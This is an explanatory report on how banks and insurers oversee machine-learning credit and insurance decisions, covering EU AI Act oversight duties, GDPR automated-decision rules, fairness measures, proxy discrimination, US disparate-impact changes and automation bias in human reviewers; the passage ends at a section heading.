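# Human oversight of AI decisions in regulated financial firms: skills, independence and culture

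## Who checks AI decisions in a financial firm

Banks, insurers and payment companies use statistical models, many built with machine learning, to decide or recommend who gets a loan, at what price, and which payments or insurance claims to stop. Human oversight means that people check these models and correct them. Firms need it partly because a model can treat a group unfairly even when nobody intended it and no single decision looks wrong. The law forbids discrimination on protected characteristics such as sex or ethnic origin. A lender can keep all of these out of its model and still disadvantage a group, because a permitted input such as a postcode can act as a proxy, or stand-in, for one of them.

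*Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) groups what legislators and scholars hope for from human overseers into three benefits: people may catch a system's errors and biases, they can answer for harm where a machine cannot, and they can take account of circumstances that a uniform rule would miss. It also lists the standing objections that overseers rely too much on the system, have too little time, or know too little to challenge it. The weight of these objections depends on the overseer, and a financial firm has several.

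### One loan application, from form to decision

In an invented but ordinary case, a nurse who moved to a new city eight months ago applies online for €10,000 to replace her car. The bank gathers her form, her recent account transactions and a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from lenders. Fixed rules first exclude applicants who are under age or bankrupt. A scoring model then estimates how likely she is to repay, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. This bank automatically approves applications that score 700 or more and refuses those below 600. The nurse scores 640, which puts her in the referral band between the two, where a person has to review the application.

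Her file joins a queue. A case reviewer, who checks a model's individual decisions or recommendations, opens it. He sees the nurse's score, the factors that lowered it most, and the model's recommendation to refuse the loan. He can ask for a payslip, grant the loan, grant a smaller one, or refuse. Granting the loan is an override, a decision that departs from the model's recommendation. The bank may want a senior colleague to sign overrides above a certain sum. A pricing model then proposes an interest rate, and the bank writes to the nurse with its answer. If she disagrees, she can complain to the bank, and then to an ombudsman or a court.

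Many people had shaped the result before the reviewer opened the file. Credit bureau staff had recorded the applicant's past repayments, possibly with errors. The model's developers had chosen its inputs and the past loans used to estimate it. A credit committee had set the cutoffs at 700 and 600, which determine which applications a person reviews.

Suppose the model wrongly deducts 30 points from anyone with less than two years at the same address, which is more than their repayment records justify. If recent immigrants are common in this group, the deduction also acts as a proxy for ethnic origin. The nurse would have scored 670 without it, but she falls in the referral band either way, so a careful reviewer can still correct her case. Her neighbour, who has the same short address history and a lower income, scores 590 when he should have scored 620. The bank refuses him within seconds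 and nobody opens his file. Case review cannot help him, however skilled the reviewers are, because the fault itself keeps his file from reaching them.

### What each overseer can see

A case reviewer sees one applicant at a time. He may well notice that the nurse's payslip does not fit her low score and grant the loan, but he cannot tell from her case alone whether the model is at fault or she is an exception. He also sees no applicants with scores below 600, where the fault does most of its damage.

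A second kind of overseer monitors outcomes across a whole portfolio, such as every personal loan application in a month, including automatic refusals. Analysts in this role may never read an individual file. They compare approval rates, prices, arrears and overrides between groups of customers, using fairness measures that each have weaknesses. They could find that the bank refuses recent movers far more often than other applicants, but they cannot tell from the totals alone whether differences in repayment explain the gap.

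A validator, who did not build the model, tests it as a whole before and during its use. Unlike the reviewer and the analyst, the validator can rerun the model without the address input, compare the 30 points with actual repayments, and find the cause of the gap. But validators test only periodically, so a fault that appears a month after one test may go unexamined for a long time unless somebody alerts them.

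In a small lender, one person may both review cases and monitor the totals if the workload allows. But a developer who validates her own model defeats the purpose of validation, which is to have someone else check her choices.

### The three lines

Financial firms commonly divide responsibility for risk among three groups of staff, known as the three lines. The first line is the business, which includes the people who sell and grant loans and the developers who build models for them. They own the risk, meaning they must manage it day by day. The second line is the risk and compliance functions, which set limits for the business and check whether it keeps to them. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two, including whether the second line did the checks it claims to have done, and reports to the board of directors or its audit committee.

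Case reviewers usually belong to the first line, because granting loans is part of the business. Validators usually belong to the second. The analysts who watch the totals can sit in either, and some banks have them in both. In the example, the person best placed to come across an unfair case therefore works for the department that wanted the model and profits from it. Someone in another department is best placed to explain the unfairness but does not see the queue. Neither of them can normally switch the model off. That power tends to lie with a senior manager or a committee, who see the files and test results only if someone brings them.

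### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Leaseurope, a leasing trade body, notes that these include systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness. They also include systems used for risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. Systems used for company loans, motor insurance and home insurance fall outside the class. The Act also expressly exempts models for detecting financial fraud, so the provisions below do not protect a customer whose payment such a model blocks.

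The AI Act splits the work between a system's provider and the deployer that uses it. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. A bank that builds its own scoring model is therefore both provider and deployer, while a bank that buys one is normally only a deployer.

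Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. In the wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply it in such a way that overseers can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
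- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

In the loan example, no single person in the bank does all five. The case reviewer interprets the AI's output and can override it, and a manager controls the stop button. Anomalies like the one that hurt the neighbour show up in the totals, which the analyst has but the reviewer doesn't. A bank that names only its case reviewers as overseers would struggle to cover the whole list, and the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves unclear how much of it each person must cover.

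The deployer's obligations are shorter. The second paragraph of the article, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority is the most demanding of these requirements. A reviewer who understands the score perfectly but needs two signatures for every override, and has to explain each one to a sales manager, has competence but little authority. Neither article specifies training hours, caseload or rank. Corrêa and her co-authors list organisation and the duration of oversight among the gaps in the Act.

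Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise how the Act divides duties between provider and deployer. Only the provider has to enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs among the deployer's reviewers, and psychological research traces it to organisation and motivation as well as design. A software company can put a warning on the screen, but it doesn't control the length of the bank's review queue. A bank that builds its own model has both duties, though they often fall to different departments. The article also argues that showing a reviewer gave in to automation bias requires knowing the right answer, which often nobody does. In lending, for example, an applicant whom the bank refuses never gets the chance to show that she would have repaid.

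Deployers must monitor how a high-risk system operates, but financial institutions also get a concession: they meet this duty by complying with the internal governance rules of financial services law. The concession covers only monitoring, so they must still assign competent people. Under the same article, a firm that uses such a system to make or assist decisions about people must tell them so. This matters to the neighbour because he cannot easily question a model he has not heard of.

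### The literacy duty and the new dates

Article 4 sets a more general duty that covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Originally, providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Since legislators softened the duty in July 2026, firms must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. According to the recitals of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a strict duty did not suit every kind of firm and burdened smaller ones in particular. The duty still applies when a firm outsources the work. The *AI literacy* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, includes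 contractors and service providers who operate or use AI on a firm's behalf, which would cover an outside company that reviews a bank's referrals.

The amending law also postponed the high-risk rules, which were due on 2 August 2026. For the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those for credit scoring and life and health insurance, they now apply from 2 December 2027. *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, on ai-act-law.eu, gives the same date. The recitals attribute the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. So in October 2026 the softened literacy duty is the only general duty in force under the Act that covers the skill of a bank's reviewers, and the firmer requirement of competence, training and authority is more than a year away.

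The rules will reach some models even later. Under a grace period explained in the recitals, a system that a firm lawfully put into service before the rules apply stays outside them unless its design changes significantly. A bank could start using a scoring model in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting Articles 14 or 26. Because lenders update their scoring models fairly often, they will probably need to know how much retraining on new data counts as a significant change of design.

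### Data protection law, the SCHUFA case and the UK rule

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, also already applies to both the nurse and the neighbour. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The neighbour can therefore have a human look at his refusal, but only if he knows he has this right and asks.

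Whether the nurse's case falls outside Article 22 depends on what her human reviewer did. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A reviewer who approves a refusal without reading the file does not meet that standard.

In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. When she asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, it gave her only general information and withheld the rest as a trade secret. It argued that it merely calculated a number and that the lender made the decision. The judges reasoned that,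 if this were so, nobody would owe her an explanation of the score, because the lender did not have one and the bureau would not have to give one. The ruling concerned an outside bureau, and it is less clear how far it extends to a model that a bank runs for itself. Even so, it is fairly plain from the ruling that a human signature does not stop a lending decision from counting as automated if the score has in effect already decided the case.

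The wording of Article 22 may change. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reports that a separate EU proposal to amend the GDPR was still in the legislative process in July 2026, after governments had disagreed over its content.

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with new provisions, under which a decision counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, a firm must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, as in credit scoring. The EU forbids solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applies, while British law generally permits them with safeguards and keeps tighter conditions for decisions that use sensitive data such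 as health or ethnic origin. The safeguards are much the same as in the EU: information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result.

### Four steps from a fault to its correction

None of these laws guarantees that a bank will remove the 30-point deduction. People at the bank first have to complete four steps.

1. Someone sees the fault. A reviewer may notice that the third recent mover in a week has a sound payslip and a poor score, or an analyst may find the gap in the totals.
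2. Whoever saw it reports it. Passing a concern to someone with the power to change or stop the model is called escalation, and an override is no substitute for it. The reviewer who grants the nurse her loan has mended one decision and left the deduction in place.
3. Someone with that power listens, which means reading the report, finding out whether it is right and giving people time to work on it.
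4. The firm changes the model or the decision. Developers correct the deduction, or the committee moves a cut-off or withdraws the model. Somebody also has to go back to the neighbour, whose refusal stands until the bank reopens it.

Each step depends on the one before it, so modest failure rates compound quickly. If each step succeeded 80% of the time when reached, only about 41% of faults would be corrected. These figures are invented, but they show how a firm can train its reviewers well and still leave most faults uncorrected. Training mainly helps reviewers see faults. Whether they report them depends more on what happened to the last colleague who did, and on whether a reporting route exists. Articles 14 and 26(2) mainly concern seeing faults and having the power to override individual decisions. They leave it to the firm to set up a route from reviewers to the people who can change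 the model.

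## How reviewers can tell that a model's outcomes are unfair

A reviewer sees a low score and a few plausible reasons for it whether a refusal is fair or unfair. To detect unfairness between groups, someone has to compare many applicants, and what to look for depends on how the bias got into the model.

### How bias enters a model

Developers train a scoring model on records of past applicants, each labelled with the outcome the model should learn to predict. If the label is whether an underwriter approved the application, the model learns to imitate the underwriters, including any prejudice they had. Its developers may then report excellent accuracy, because they are measuring how well the model agrees with the decisions it copied. Reviewers can detect the prejudice from repayments. If underwriters held one group to a stricter standard, its members will repay more often than other borrowers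 with the same score.

Using repayment as the label removes the underwriters' opinions but not all of their influence, because only approved applicants have a repayment record and the model learns nothing directly about the people whom earlier staff turned away. Koide (2022) points out in *AI for good*, a Brookings Institution report on machine learning in lending, that lenders charge riskier borrowers more, and that the higher price can itself make default more likely. A model that wrongly rates a group as risky can therefore help cause the defaults it predicted, and comparing scores with repayments will miss part of the error.

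Thin data can also make a model's outcomes unfair. Credit bureaus mostly record how people repaid earlier loans, so they have little information on anyone who has never had one. Koide cites estimates that nearly 50 million American adults lack enough history for the most widely used scoring models, and that Black consumers are nearly twice as likely as white consumers to be unscored or scored as subprime. A model with little information about someone tends to score them close to the average for people who look similar on paper, so good payers in such a group score too low and bad payers too high. An analyst would notice that scores separate repayers from defaulters less well in this group than in others, and that unusually many refusals are attributed to a short credit history. More information can help. VantageScore, a credit-scoring company, claims that machine learning also helped, making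 its scores for people without recent payment history about 16% more accurate for bank cards and 12% for car loans.

Proxies are the hardest to spot by eye. In a short scorecard, a developer can check the list of inputs for any that might stand in for ethnic origin. Machine learning models combine inputs in ways nobody chose, and Koide warns that they could reconstruct an applicant's race or gender from correlations in the data. An analyst can check for this by building a second model that predicts each applicant's group from the same inputs. If its predictions are accurate, the inputs contain enough information to act as a proxy. The analyst can then rerun the scoring model without the suspect input. If the gap between groups shrinks and the predictions of repayment hardly get worse, the input did little except separate the groups. This test would reveal the problem with the 30-point deduction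 for a short address history.

Some gaps in outcomes between groups come from outside the model. Koide notes that the median white household in the United States had eight times the net worth of the median Black household in 2019. A model with perfect data would still find differences in ability to repay, and the common fairness measures account for them in very different ways.

### Four measures, one bank

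Suppose that a bank receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and that we know, as no real bank does, who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 700 | 600 |
| Approved | 600 | 450 |
| Approved and would repay | 560 | 420 |

Analysts commonly use four measures to compare the groups:

- **Approval-rate gap** = approval rate of A − approval rate of B. Here it is 60% − 45% = 15 percentage points.
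- **Adverse impact ratio** = approval rate of B ÷ approval rate of A, where A is the most favoured group. Here it is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75.
- **True-positive-rate gap.** The true-positive rate is the number approved who would repay ÷ the number of all applicants who would repay. It is 560 ÷ 700 = 80% for A and 420 ÷ 600 = 70% for B, a gap of 10 points.
- **Repayment among the approved** = the number approved who would repay ÷ the number approved. It is 560 ÷ 600 = 93.3% for A and 420 ÷ 450 = 93.3% for B, so there is no gap at all.

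Campaigners for group B could point out that the bank turned away 30% of the good payers in B and only 20% of those in A. The bank's risk department could reply that its loans to both groups perform identically, and both sides would be right. The adverse impact ratio here is 0.75, below the 0.8 that analysts often use as a benchmark, a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring. But the ratio alone does not show whether the model is at fault or the groups differ in their ability to repay.

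### Why the measures disagree

The measures are tied together by simple arithmetic. For any group,

approval rate = share who would repay × true-positive rate ÷ repayment among the approved.

For group A this gives 0.70 × 0.80 ÷ 0.933 = 0.60, and for group B 0.60 × 0.70 ÷ 0.933 = 0.45. Dividing the second line by the first splits the adverse impact ratio into its parts:

0.75 = (0.60 ÷ 0.70) × (0.70 ÷ 0.80) × (0.933 ÷ 0.933) = 0.857 × 0.875 × 1.

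The ratio of 0.857 reflects how many people in each group would repay, so the bank cannot change it by moving its cut-off. It would still be 0.857 if the bank equalised both the true-positive rates and repayment among the approved. To raise it to 1, the bank would have to accept a gap between the groups on one of those two measures. A lender can satisfy all three measures at once only if the groups would repay at the same rate, leaving aside trivial cases such as a bank that approves nobody.

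The conflict becomes clearer if the bank approves more people from group B and keeps group A's approvals the same. Suppose 60 of the next 75 applicants in B, ranked by score, would repay, and 50 of the 75 after them would.

| Approved in B | Adverse impact ratio | True-positive rate in B (A: 80%) | Repayment among the approved in B (A: 93.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 0.75 | 70% | 93.3% |
| 525 | 0.875 | 80% | 91.4% |
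| 600 | 1.00 | 88.3% | 88.3% |

Each row meets one standard and fails the others. The table only illustrates the arithmetic, since a separate cut-off for one group would usually be unlawful in itself. Choosing which row is fair means judging who should bear the model's errors, which statistics cannot settle. A firm does better to make that judgement before it sees the results, because a manager who picks the measure afterwards can nearly always find one that the model passes.

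Repayment among approved applicants needs the most caution because it is the easiest outcome measure to produce. A bank only has to wait and see which loans go bad. The true-positive rate also requires knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid. Lenders can estimate this by checking credit bureau records to see whether those applicants repaid loans elsewhere, or by approving a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off. The bureau check misses anyone whom every lender refused, and the random sample costs money. So a bank that uses only its own loan records would find nothing wrong in this example. Equal average repayment can also hide unequal standards. If a group contains many very safe borrowers, its average will look good even if the bank also approves weak applicants from that group whom it would refuse from another.

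### What forty files can show

If a case reviewer at this bank receives 40 files drawn at random from all the applications, 20 from each group, the model will on average have approved 12 of the 20 in group A and 9 of the 20 in group B. That is a gap of three approvals, but the gap varies a lot by chance from one sample to another. The variance of the number of approvals is the number of files × the approval rate × the refusal rate, which is 20 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 4.8 for A and 20 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 4.95 for B. The standard deviation of the gap, which measures its typical chance variation, is the square root of the sum of these variances, about 3.1 approvals.

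The expected gap is therefore no bigger than the chance variation. About one reviewer in five would see no gap, or a gap in favour of group B. Even if the model approved both groups at the same rate, about one in five would see a gap of three or more against group B. A reviewer could therefore read all 40 files perfectly and be unable to tell the two models apart.

Over all 2,000 applications, the gap is 15 percentage points, with a standard error (a measure of how much an estimate varies by chance) of about 2.2 points. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap nearly seven times its standard error. An analyst would need about 170 decisions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, and roughly nine times as many to detect a 5-point gap.

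A reviewer soon gets through 340 files, so in principle she could keep a tally. But unlike the random queue in the example, her real queue holds only the referral band, so the gap between groups among her files may be much smaller or larger than the gap among all applicants. She may not know who belongs to which group, and after a few weeks she will remember the striking cases better than the ordinary ones. Experiments are needed to show whether people notice bias that researchers plant in a model's recommendations. But because of the arithmetic, even a trained reviewer who can recognise a bad reason for a refusal needs someone else's totals to recognise a biased model.

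### When the firm does not know who is in which group

The bank usually records age and often sex. Ethnic origin is much harder to collect because the GDPR treats it as sensitive data, which firms may process only on narrow grounds. The AI Act does let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. In the United States, lenders generally may not ask about race except for mortgages. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's latest rewrite of the main lending regulation, keeps an exception that lets lenders collect this information to test themselves.

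Lenders that do not collect data on applicants' group membership can estimate that membership. A common American method uses the applicant's surname to estimate the probability that she belongs to a group, then updates the probability using her address. Suppose census figures show that 30% of people with her surname belong to group B and 70% to group A, and that her neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 members of group B nationally and 1 in every 10,000 members of group A. The probability that she belongs to group B is then 0.3 × 3 ÷ (0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1), or about 56%. The analyst counts her as 0.56 of a member of B and 0.44 of a member of A, rather than assigning her to one group, and adds up these fractions across thousands of applicants.

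The result is useful for totals, though it can mislead there too, and it is nearly useless for judging one person. If the analyst sorts people into groups and a random 20% of each labelled group really belongs to the other, true approval rates of 60% and 45% are measured as 57% and 48%, and the adverse impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84. Labelling errors alone then make a model that fails the 0.8 rule of thumb appear to pass it. Errors that are not random can push the estimate either way, for instance if members of group B who live in mostly A neighbourhoods also have higher incomes.

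### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Once an analyst has found a gap, it helps to ask whether the bank could predict repayment about as well with a smaller one. Often it could, because many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. Koide describes how lenders traditionally looked for the inputs that contributed most to the gap and then dropped or changed them. A 2024 law-firm article on Mondaq recommends building several models for the same task and comparing how they affect different groups.

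In a hypothetical search, developers might measure accuracy as the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted.

| Model | Accuracy | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 78.0% | 0.75 |
| Without length of address | 77.9% | 0.81 |
| Trained with a penalty for unequal approval | 74.0% | 0.90 |

The model without the address input is almost as accurate as the current one, so it would be difficult to defend keeping the current one. The model with the penalty is noticeably less accurate, which means more bad loans or more refusals of good payers, and someone senior has to decide whether the gain in fairness is worth it. The developers should then test their preferred model on applications that weren't used to train or compare the candidates, because if they compare fifty candidates on the same data, the lead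 of the one with the best ratio will be partly luck.

Koide runs FinRegLab, a research organisation that tested such methods with Stanford academics. She reports that automated searches did better than the traditional approach on some tasks, and that complex models make human oversight more important. Some of these techniques also carry legal risk because they feed group membership into the model, which may count as treating applicants differently because of race, even if the purpose is to help. Lenders have long wanted clearer rules. In June 2024 the Consumer Federation of America and Consumer Reports asked the CFPB for guidance on how to search for less discriminatory models and document the search. The agency has since moved in the opposite direction.

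### Discrimination law in the EU and the UK

Under European law, discrimination can be direct or indirect. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, for example by deducting points from women. Firms can rarely justify it. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. A firm can defend such a rule if the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, the rule must be a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, which in practice is much the same test.

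Neither system sets a numerical threshold, so an adverse impact ratio of 0.75 does not by itself prove that a model is unfair. It shows a disadvantage, which the firm then has to explain. Limiting losses on bad loans is a legitimate aim. But the 30-point deduction is larger than the repayment records support, and a model without it would limit losses just as well, so the bank would struggle to show that the deduction is necessary. Searching for a less discriminatory model therefore matters in Europe too, although European statutes do not use that phrase.

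Protection in lending also depends on the characteristic. EU directives forbid discrimination by ethnic origin and sex in access to goods and services generally, while the EU's general equal-treatment directive on age, religion and disability covers only employment. Consumer credit has a broader rule in Article 6 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which forbids discrimination in the conditions for granting credit on any ground in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, including age, religion and disability. Lenders may still offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them. Member states must apply the directive from 20 November 2026, and many already have national laws that go further than the older directives. The UK Act covers all of these characteristics but gives lenders and insurers some leeway to use age when assessing risk.

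Whether a court finds discrimination can depend on which groups an analyst compares. In 2017, in case C-668/15, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Danish lender that had asked a man born in Bosnia for extra proof of identity before financing a car. The lender asked this of everyone whose driving licence showed a birthplace outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. The court found no discrimination on ethnic origin, partly because the rule did not single out any particular ethnic group. A validator who shows only that immigrants in general fare worse may therefore not have shown indirect discrimination under EU law. The validator would have to break the figures down by origin, which leaves fewer applicants in each group and makes any gap harder to distinguish from chance.

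### What US regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

American law has a similar pair of concepts. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact arises when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, unless the practice meets a legitimate business need that the lender cannot reasonably meet in a less harmful way. This condition gave lenders a legal reason to search for less discriminatory models. For credit in general, the legal basis was the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and the CFPB's Regulation B. Regulation B had included an "effects test" since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* from the consumer-law centre NCLC.

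In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Legal 500's *CFPB Releases Annual Fair Lending Report For 2025* (2026) reports that the CFPB closed every open examination and investigation that relied on the doctrine. The CFPB proposed a new Regulation B in November 2025 and published the final version on 22 April 2026. It states that the Act does not provide for the effects test. The rule still forbids proxies, but only where someone designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic. It took effect on 21 July 2026, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, notes that the rule's opponents did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime.

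The dispute is over whether the 1974 Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, covers effects. The CFPB argues that these words do not mention effects. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* adds that the agency also fears pushing lenders into balancing applicants by race, which could breach the Constitution. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a campaign group, and three other plaintiffs sued in May 2026. In their complaint, they accuse the agency of overturning fifty years of consistent interpretation (NFHA, 2026). They also argue, according to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, that the Supreme Court treated the same words as covering effects in *Griggs*, its founding case on employment discrimination. Two of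 the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fairness analysis to lenders and so have a commercial interest in the answer.

The challengers can cite a 1976 Senate report, quoted in the CFPB's own rule, that says courts are free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. But a committee report is not the statute, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this Act allows courts to do so. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach that court and thinks its conservative majority may well side with the agency. Written arguments run until January 2027. Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second lawsuit in October 2026.

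A US lender would still be unwise to stop measuring outcomes. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. In January, the federal housing department, HUD (2026), proposed revising its regulations on such claims. According to a later HUD notice, the change would remove those regulations, but a regulator cannot overturn a Supreme Court ruling. States also enforce their own laws. In September 2026, NFHA (2026) welcomed guidance from fourteen state attorneys general who said they would continue to enforce civil-rights protections, including in lending. Outcome data can matter even where the law prohibits only intentional discrimination. That same month, the Small Business Administration dropped disparate impact from its rules for recipients of its aid but left people free to use unequal outcomes as evidence of intentional discrimination,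 as National Law Review's *SBA Drops Disparate Impact but Says Workforce Data Can Still Prove Intent* explains. A lender that keeps using a proxy after its own analyst has identified it will have trouble explaining its records.

### Earnest, a lender that did not test

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that it had failed to test its models for disparate impact (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations and no court has ruled on them, but the settlement document, the Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes in unusual detail how bias can get into a lender's models and stay there.

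Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate at the applicant's college or university as an input. This lowered the scores of people who had attended colleges where many others had defaulted, whatever their own record. The Attorney General's Office alleges that, as a result, Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to be rejected and to get worse loan terms. People, rather than machine learning, had chosen the model's variables and weights because they expected them to predict default. Earnest could have run the model with and without the input and compared the results for each group, but the Office says that Earnest never tested the effect of individual inputs.

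Human judgement made matters worse. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override the model on approvals and price, but the firm had no written policy on exceptions and did not routinely record them. A five-page appendix listed factors to consider but did not explain how to balance them. Some applicants with similar finances got different results, and staff worried in internal chats that colleagues were misapplying adjustments. The Office alleges that Earnest then designed the model for a later product, new student loans, at least partly to replicate these decisions. If that is right, the model learned from underwriters' decisions without anyone having checked whether those decisions predicted repayment.

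Another rule worked like the cut-off that excluded the nurse's neighbour. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card, the US permanent residence permit, without assessing whether they could repay. The reasons Earnest gave refused applicants were also unreliable. Employees chose them from a drop-down menu that at times lacked entries for the educational inputs, so they picked other reasons. A reviewer who tallied the reasons to look for a pattern would therefore have counted wrong ones.

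Earnest's written policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met the company's fair-lending rules. According to the Office, the compliance officer never received any certifications.

The settlement requires Earnest to test its models every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. Earnest must stop using the college default rate and drop the green-card rule. It must keep a record of the inputs, the model's prediction, how staff used it, the decision and the price for each application, and the repayment history for each loan it makes. Reviewers can use these records, with an estimate of each applicant's group, to calculate the approval-rate gap, the adverse impact ratio and repayment among the approved. They cannot calculate the true-positive rate, because Earnest will not know which of the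 people it refused would have repaid. The settlement document gives no approval rates, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gaps at Earnest were.

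## What people do when they review a model's recommendation

Earnest's underwriters could override their model, but a case reviewer improves on a model only if she can tell its bad recommendations from its good ones. Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations and gets 10 of them wrong. A reviewer who accepts them all has 10 errors. A reviewer who overrides 10 at random corrects one error and spoils nine good recommendations on average, which leaves 18 errors. A skilled reviewer who also overrides 10 might correct eight errors and spoil two good recommendations, which leaves 4 errors.

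A careless reviewer and a skilled one can have the same override rate, so a manager who watches only that rate cannot tell them apart. An override removes an error if the model was wrong and adds one if it was right. Overriding reduces errors only if the reviewer is right in more than half of the cases where she disagrees with the model, which is hard when the model is right 90% of the time.

### How reviews go wrong

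A reviewer with automation bias would see the nurse's score of 640 and the recommendation to refuse her, and confirm the refusal without opening her payslip. This is understandable when the model is usually right. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua theorised that people make less effort as an AI system improves, so people working with a very good system can get worse results than people working with a mediocre one. He tested this outside finance, on 181 professional recruiters who each reviewed 44 CVs, and found that those who trusted a strong system too much screened CVs less well. A bank that improves its scoring model may likewise get less from its reviewers, because someone who has just read 200 sound recommendations has little reason to read the next file closely.

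Time pressure also triggers automation bias. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI system that was wrong half the time. When workers had to answer within 30 seconds to earn a bonus, they took about 20 seconds instead of 30, and their accuracy fell slightly. Those who saw explanations of the advice became worse both at taking good advice and at resisting bad advice. A fine for wrong answers mostly made people worse too, although the researchers had expected it to make them more careful. Spotting fake hotel reviews is very different from credit work, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be among a bank's staff.

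People may also feel less responsible for a decision that a machine proposed. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people who followed a biased algorithm did not necessarily feel guilty, perhaps because they treated the algorithm as an authority.

The opposite failure, which researchers call algorithm aversion, is to dismiss a model's good advice. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) lists several triggers from earlier studies. People forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's, and they distrust algorithms on questions that seem subjective or have high stakes. Professionals may also see algorithms as a threat to their authority.

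A reviewer can also discount good advice by reasoning badly about it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated the predictions and their own information as independent evidence when the two overlapped. A credit reviewer could easily make the second mistake by marking the nurse down for a missed payment on her credit report when the model has already deducted points for it.

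Finally, a reviewer may follow advice only when it fits her own view, which is known as selective reliance. Gaudeul et al. cite a study of police officers who followed an AI system's advice when it matched their professional intuition. Selective reliance can also arise when a reviewer has a goal that the model doesn't account for, such as keeping loyal customers when the model only estimates repayment. This failure is the hardest to catch by checking individual files, because the reviewer can give a sensible reason whether she agrees with the model or overrides it.

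### Fair and discriminatory advice for 1,411 professionals

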